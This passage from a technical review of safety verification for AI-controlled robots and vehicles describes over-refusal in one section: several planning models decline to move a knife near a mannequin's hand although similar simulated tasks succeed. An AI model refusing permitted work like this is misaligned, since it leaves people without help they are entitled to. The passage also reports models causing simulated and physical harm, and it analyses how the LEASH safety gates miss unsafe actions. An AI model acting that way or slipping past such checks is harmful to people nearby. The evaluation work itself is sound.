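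Their safeguard, LEASH, adds three gates around the planning model:

- The task gate reviews the instruction and can end the task.
- The action gate reviews each proposed action before it starts.
- The commit gate pauses a longer movement before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

Each gate sends the camera images and a written policy of 13 rules to Jev, a fast model that returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The harness, the program that connects the model to the robot, goes ahead only if the score is above a threshold. If the action or commit gate blocks a proposal, the planner, which receives the same 13 rules, has to propose something else.

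The researchers tested six models released in September 2026, though not every model in both settings. People judged the outcomes, and "harm" included situations that would probably have caused damage, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The simulated figures cover 276 runs each:

| Planning model | Simulated harm, no LEASH | With LEASH | Physical harm, no LEASH | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
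| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

LEASH achieved this without making the robots refuse everything. The share of simulated runs that ended safely and successfully rose for all four models, including from 79% to 81% for GPT-6 Astra and from 23% to 51% for GPT-6 Luna. The gates added less than 2% to the average running time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In the memory tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra's safe successes fell from 67% to 49%, and it had caused no harm there without the gates. The physical results are weak evidence, since no harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of about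 21%.

LEASH contains almost no symbolic reasoning. Its rules are sentences in a prompt, and a learned model decides whether an action breaks them. Simple code compares the score with the threshold and identifies when the gripper opens or the robot pours. The experiment therefore tests the value of a written policy and a separate check, but provides little evidence about whether a logical rule engine would do better.

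The comparison also can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the gates, because the models without LEASH received neither. The records suggest that the policy accounted for much of the effect. In simulation, Jev's task gate blocked only about half of the harmful goals, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the others themselves. The policy also fits the benchmark closely. One rule forbids carrying open drinks over things that must stay dry, and others cover allergies, medicine doses and hot pans, all of which appear in the tasks. Hazards that the policy doesn't name would be a harder test.

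The action gate's accuracy of more than 99% covers only the actions it approved, because blocked actions never ran and the researchers could not score them. With a careful planner, nearly all proposals are safe, so a gate that approved everything would also score well. When the weaker GPT-6 Luna did the planning, the gate approved at least 25 unsafe actions.

A separate model can catch a planner's misjudgment of a hazard in plain view. But Jev looks at the same camera images as the planner, so the two can miss the same thing, and the chance that both fail can't be found by multiplying their failure rates. On the physical robot, where the images were worse, the task gate's accuracy with GPT-6 Astra fell from 81% to 73%. Once a movement has begun, only opening the gripper or pouring triggers another review, so the gates don't stop an arm that is already carrying a knife towards a hand. With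 Gemini 4 Argon, the harm rate in tasks where something changes partway was 18% without LEASH and 20% with it.

Two of the physical tasks were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and putting a knife down near it. In simulation without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra had safely completed 30 of 36 runs of similar tasks, such as moving an object past someone's arm or handing over a sharp tool. On the physical robot, it and three other models declined both tasks, although the "person" was a mannequin. When the researchers replaced the arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules caused the refusals. This caution prevents harm, but a robot that stops whenever someone is near can't do useful tasks such as handing a nurse a pair of scissors.

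### Hazards that the planner ignores and hazards that nobody reports

How much a rule check helps depends on why the planner failed. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test of household planning, models often identified a hazard when asked about it but carried on with the task. A rule check suits this failure well because the hazard is already in the description and the rule applies every time. The second most common failure was not detecting the hazard at all, and a check that reads the same description will miss the hazard too.

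*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) examined records of real robots following harmful instructions and found that the models most often failed to refuse because they misidentified the object. The timing of refusals also supports checking at every step, because the models seem to check for danger only once, at the start. Of 214 refusals on safety grounds, only 12 came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image.

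*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives an example of an inherited error. A vision-language model generates safety constraints from the scene, and a controller enforces them. In one of five trials, the model listed the bin and the table as obstacles but omitted a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image. The controller enforced every constraint it received, but none covered the wet floor.

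Contact between the robot and its surroundings is another weak point. According to *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), models can describe a wall that fills the view of the arm's camera and still not conclude that the arm has hit it. Other sources, such as joint positions and force sensors, are better for detecting contact. *STAGE* (2026) presents a check on whether a robot's actions match the meaning of its instructions. It warns that the check doesn't verify collision risk or a stable grasp, and that passing it could create false confidence.

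Some of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 was physical. Both models struck the tabletop with the arm, and Grok 4.7 also hit the wrist camera. A barrier filter that used the measured joint positions and the known height of the table could have stopped those movements without identifying any objects. But it would also have let the arm lower a phone gently into the water, so a robot like this needs both a barrier filter and a check that considers what the objects are.

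## Testing the assembled system for rare failures

Good scores for the parts are weak evidence that the whole system works. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems*, Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues gave a system the correct rules, such as "this event must always follow that one", and trained it to judge whether sequences of images obeyed them. The system identified about 80% of the images correctly, but it judged only 52% to 71% of whole sequences correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Each sequence contained at least 30 images, and a network with 80% accuracy would identify all of 30 images correctly only about 0.1% of the time if its errors were independent. But Lorello and colleagues mainly blame a different stage, which tracks progress through the rule and had overfitted to the training sequences.

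Testing only one module can make the more dangerous of two settings look safer. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) describes robot simulations in which the researchers changed only the weight that the route planner gave to the remaining distance. Misdetections rose from 54% to 64%, but collisions fell from 14% to 2%.

### A contract for the taxiing aircraft

The cheapest tests start on paper. A contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when the assumption holds. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using such contracts for systems that contain neural networks. The simplest version has two steps:

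1. Show that the rules keep the vehicle safe whenever the network's reports satisfy some condition.
2. Show that the network's reports satisfy that condition.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the weakest condition that makes the first step work, so that the contract demands no more of the network than safety requires. Their software takes a model of the controller and the aircraft, lets the network report anything at all, and works back from each failure to the reports that caused it. In the smallest version, the aircraft has three positions (left, centre, right) and three headings, so there are nine possible reports:

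| True state | Commands that avoid an immediate failure | Acceptable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 9 of 9 |
| Right, straight | go straight, turn left | 6 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | turn left | 3 of 9 |

In the last row, the controller turns left if the network reports "right, pointing right", "right, straight" or "centre, pointing right". The contract therefore requires one of these three reports, two of which are wrong but harmless. If position and heading errors are independent, the paper's error rates imply that TaxiNet identifies this state exactly in only 31% of images but meets the contract in 74%. TaxiNet still fails the second step, because the other 26% of reports lead to a dangerous command. The engineers now know to collect retraining images taken from the right of the line with the aircraft pointing further right.

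Nobody can prove the second step for a camera and a large network, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also turn the contract into a monitor that runs on the aircraft and aborts when a report could lead to failure. The monitor needs only 7 states for three positions and 301 for 101. In the model, the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway, even though the monitor receives only the network's reports. This works because the modelled aircraft starts at a known point and executes every command exactly, so the monitor can track its true position from the commands alone. A gust of wind would make that calculation wrong. The probability that the monitor aborts a run also approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

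In their 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues recommend writing the whole interface specification described earlier as a contract of this kind. Writing down both sides can expose a conflict before any test drive. For example, it could have exposed the conflict between Uber's path prediction and its operator training about where pedestrians cross. But a contract can't expose an assumption that neither team thought to write down.

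### Computing the failure rate of the closed loop

If the network sometimes breaks its contract, the next step is to compute how often this leads to a failure. In their closed-loop analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a confusion matrix:

1. Turn the counts in the matrix, which came from 11,108 labelled images, into probabilities. Of 7,035 images with a straight heading, TaxiNet labelled 4,748 "straight", which gives 0.675.
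2. Combine these probabilities with the controller's rules and a model of the aircraft's motion.
3. Let a model checker add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

The first three decisions are short enough to work out by hand from the published model. An aircraft that is on the line and pointing straight should go straight, but it receives that command only 61% of the time. It turns right by mistake 27% of the time and left 12%. Three paths account for almost all the early failures:

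| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn, then another right turn | 0.266 × 0.037 | 1.0% |
| Right turn, straight on to the far right, then a wrong command | 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.198 | 1.0% |
| Straight on, then two right turns | 0.614 × 0.266 × 0.037 | 0.6% |

The aircraft therefore fails within three decisions about 2.6% of the time. All three paths include a mistaken right turn. This usually happens because TaxiNet reads 30% of straight headings as "pointing left" and the controller turns right to compensate. An engineer who knew only that overall heading accuracy was 70% could not have known to fix this error first.

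The model checker analysed 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. When computing confidence intervals, however, the software couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image if activity inside the network matches patterns associated with errors. The aircraft then takes another image, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82% of images, and TaxiNet's heading accuracy on those images was 76%, up from 70% without the guard. The modelled aircraft failed less often and almost never aborted, because ten independent rejections have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. However, it is doubtful that the rejections are independent, as in the earlier case of glare.

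### Errors that recur

The same assumption affects the whole calculation, because the model draws each misreading independently of the last. Suppose that a car takes 100 images as it approaches an obstacle, and hits it if the network misses the obstacle in three consecutive images. Three networks each miss it in 1% of all images:

| When the misses occur | Chance of a collision per approach |
|---|---|
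| At random | 0.01% |
| In bursts of five images, about one burst per 500 images | 18% |
| In every image of one approach in 100 | 1% |

All three networks score 99% accuracy on shuffled images. Bursts of errors are the worst because each burst is long enough to cause a collision, and they affect many more approaches than a fault whose errors all occur in a single approach.

Real systems may fail only after a longer run of errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of 14 in a row would be $10^{-28}$. In practice, almost all the risk comes from causes of missed detections that last for many images.

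Watson and colleagues calculated the effect of lasting darkness on the taxiing aircraft. They assumed that it starts on the line and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%, and computed the worst-case chance of failure over 40 steps:

| Light | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

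The last row corresponds to a single confusion matrix for all images, which overstates the risk tenfold on a bright day and understates it by more than 40% in the dark.

They also derive a bound for longer journeys through changing conditions. Suppose each stretch of the journey carries a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ in any light, and an aircraft that survives one stretch satisfies the same starting condition for the next. Then $k$ stretches, in any order, carry a total risk of at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$, which has the same form as the earlier bound for shields with a risk threshold. The difficult part is finding a starting condition that each stretch preserves and that keeps $\varepsilon$ small.

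Error rates may be different at a new airport. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, first compute the worst-case safety of a system over intervals of error rates. They then collect runs in the new surroundings and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. For an overall score they recommend the median across states, because states with little data can get misleadingly low scores. This seems unwise when the concern is rare failures, because up to half the states can score below the median, and they may well include the rarely visited ones near the edge of the taxiway. A reviewer should look at the scores for those states separately.

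The model of the motion can also be wrong or too coarse. Cleaveland and colleagues sensibly require that the safety probability computed from the model not exceed the real system's. Checking this still requires some runs of the real system.

### Verifying programs that contain networks

Model checking works well for a few labels and a short table of rules. When a network sits inside ordinary program code with continuous quantities, a tester can analyse the program itself. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, give this small example, in which $x$ lies between −5 and 5:

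```
y = network(x)
if y <= 1:  z = x + 10
else:       z = x - 5
check that z <= 1
```

Symbolic execution follows a whole range of inputs through each path of a program at once. If the network's output lies between −2 and 2, the result is:

| Path | Range of z | Safe? | Share of the network's output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1 | 5 to 15 | never | 0.75 |
| y > 1 | −10 to 0 | always | 0.25 |

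The program is safe only if the network always outputs more than 1. Testing the network alone couldn't reveal this, because the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 matters only in the code that follows. Ordinary training can't easily fix the problem either. A small change in $y$ has no effect on $z$ unless $y$ crosses 1, so there is usually no error signal.

Yang and Chaudhuri's method creates a signal by giving each path a weight $p$, here its share of the output range, and an unsafeness $u$. Training then reduces

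$$C = \sum_{\text{paths}} p \times u$$

If $u$ is the largest amount by which $z$ can exceed its limit, the unsafe path contributes 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. Shifting the network's output range to between 0 and 4 lowers this to 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, and shifting the whole range above 1 lowers it to zero. In other programs, training can also make the unsafe path less dangerous.

The researchers first tried five small programs, each with networks of three sizes. After training, they could prove all paths safe in three of the programs and 70% to 97% of them in the other two. An extended version of an earlier method, DiffAI, succeeded fully on only one program and scored zero in most of the other tests.

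They then tested four control tasks: a thermostat, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, a pole balanced on a cart, and two vehicles on a racetrack. With just 200 training examples, their method produced programs in which about 80% of the paths were provably safe. On the last three tasks, neither DiffAI nor training without a safety term produced safe programs, even with much more data. Data alone may not help, as on the racetrack, where the examples came from a route planner that avoided walls but ignored the other vehicle. Two networks could each copy the planner perfectly and still crash into each other.

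The unproved 20% may still be safe, because the analysis overestimates the ranges. Training samples only some of the paths, so it can miss an unsafe path that is very unlikely to occur. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore measured safety after training with a separate analysis that covers every path. The control tasks had only a few numbers as inputs, yet the racetrack task took about 13 hours to train. The method suits a learned controller that receives speeds and distances, but it doesn't verify a camera and its perception network.

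### Searching for failing scenarios

A simulator can run the actual network and rules together, including delays and the history of earlier images. Its weakness is that each run covers only one scenario. A search makes better use of the runs:

1. Describe a scenario with a few adjustable quantities, such as speed, light and the position of a pedestrian.
2. Run the complete system and record how close it came to breaking a requirement, for instance the lowest value of a barrier function.
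3. Change the quantities in the direction that lowered this value, and repeat until it becomes negative or the time runs out.

A single negative value disproves the claim that the system is always safe, but finding none does not by itself prove the claim, because the search may have tested the wrong cases or used a simulator whose images are too clean.

Language models may help to widen the search. In *NeuroStrata*, Zheng and colleagues propose using them to analyse sensor recordings and generate further crashes and unusual cases. This part is still a plan, and their early results concern a different component. They identify the main difficulty as making the generated cases both varied and representative of the real world. A team could use such a model to suggest scenarios, but should confirm each reported failure in the simulator and check that the scenario is physically possible.

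Tatari's August 2026 steering study shows how simpler tests can miss a rare combination. It compares the blended controller described earlier with a standard feedback controller (PID) and with each of the blend's two components: a learned policy, and model predictive control, which plans 15 steps ahead using equations for the car's motion. Tatari trained the learned policy five times and used 25 starting positions, giving 125 runs per controller. The simulated car drove at 15 m/s, and a run failed if the car strayed more than a metre from its path within 20 seconds.

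| Controller | Failed runs | Average error in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0 of 125 | 3.21 cm |
| Model predictive control | 0 of 125 | 2.76 cm |
| Learned policy | 3 of 125 | 1.76 cm |
| Blend (92% learned) | 3 of 125 | 1.80 cm |

The blend was slightly less accurate than the learned policy and failed in the same three runs. It was more accurate than model predictive control, which had no failures. Tatari states that "the hybrid is not a full safety filter". The study used a simplified car model at constant speed and included no road tests.

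In all three failures, the car started 40 centimetres to one side of its path and pointed away from it, with both errors at the largest values tested. Only 10 of the 125 runs started this way, so their failure rate was 30%, compared with zero for the other 115. The blend had handled a large sideways error and a large heading error in separate tests, so the failures are strictly an edge case, seen only when both errors were large.

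The more general lesson may come from how Tatari chose the 92% weight. Tatari tuned it on a single ordinary starting position, where the score kept improving as the learned policy gained influence. No run from that position failed, so preventing failures could not improve the score. A team that tunes a hybrid controller should include its known failing scenarios in the score.

### How many clean runs are enough

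If a system fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

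Even 50,000 trips without a death, about as many as Uber's test cars had made on the Tempe route, would only show that the death rate is probably below one in 17,000 trips. After a single failure in $n$ trips, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. A team that repairs the fault can't delete the failed run and keep the clean ones, because the repaired system is a new version and may have new faults.

This "rule of three" requires independent runs drawn from the conditions of actual use. The 125 clean runs of model predictive control don't meet that requirement. They are the same 25 runs repeated five times, because that controller doesn't depend on how the learned policy was trained, and Tatari chose their starting positions. The data therefore don't support the 2.4% bound that 125 random trials would give.

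For the same reason, $3/n$ doesn't apply to a search, which deliberately picks unusual scenarios. To turn its findings into a failure rate, a team needs to know how often each scenario occurs. If a dangerous start like Tatari's happened once in 10,000 drives and led to failure 30% of the time, it would add 3 failures per 100,000 drives. Random testing would need about 100,000 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. But the once-in-10,000 figure has to come from records of real driving, which may contain no examples of the rarest events.

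### Evidence to request from the developer

No single method covers the whole problem, so a reviewer should ask for results from several. For a system with few states, the closed-loop calculation is a good one to ask for first, because it takes little work once the team has a confusion matrix.

| Request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| How often the network breaks its contract in each state | Dangerous states hidden by a good average |
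| The failure probability of the closed loop, with an interval | A precise-looking figure based on very few images |
| Results on consecutive images, including the longest run of errors | Bursts that a shuffled test can't show |
| Separate results for each kind of light, weather and location | Conditions that pooled data conceal |
| The share of program paths proved safe, and a list of the rest | A "verified" program with unproved paths |
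| Every scenario the search tried, and every failure it found | A search that covered only easy cases |
| The same search repeated on a copy with a deliberately planted fault | A search too weak to find a known problem |
| The number of independent runs of the current version | Repeated runs, or runs of older software, counted as new evidence |
| Logs of what passed between the modules in each failed run | Whether the network, the rules or the interface caused the failure |
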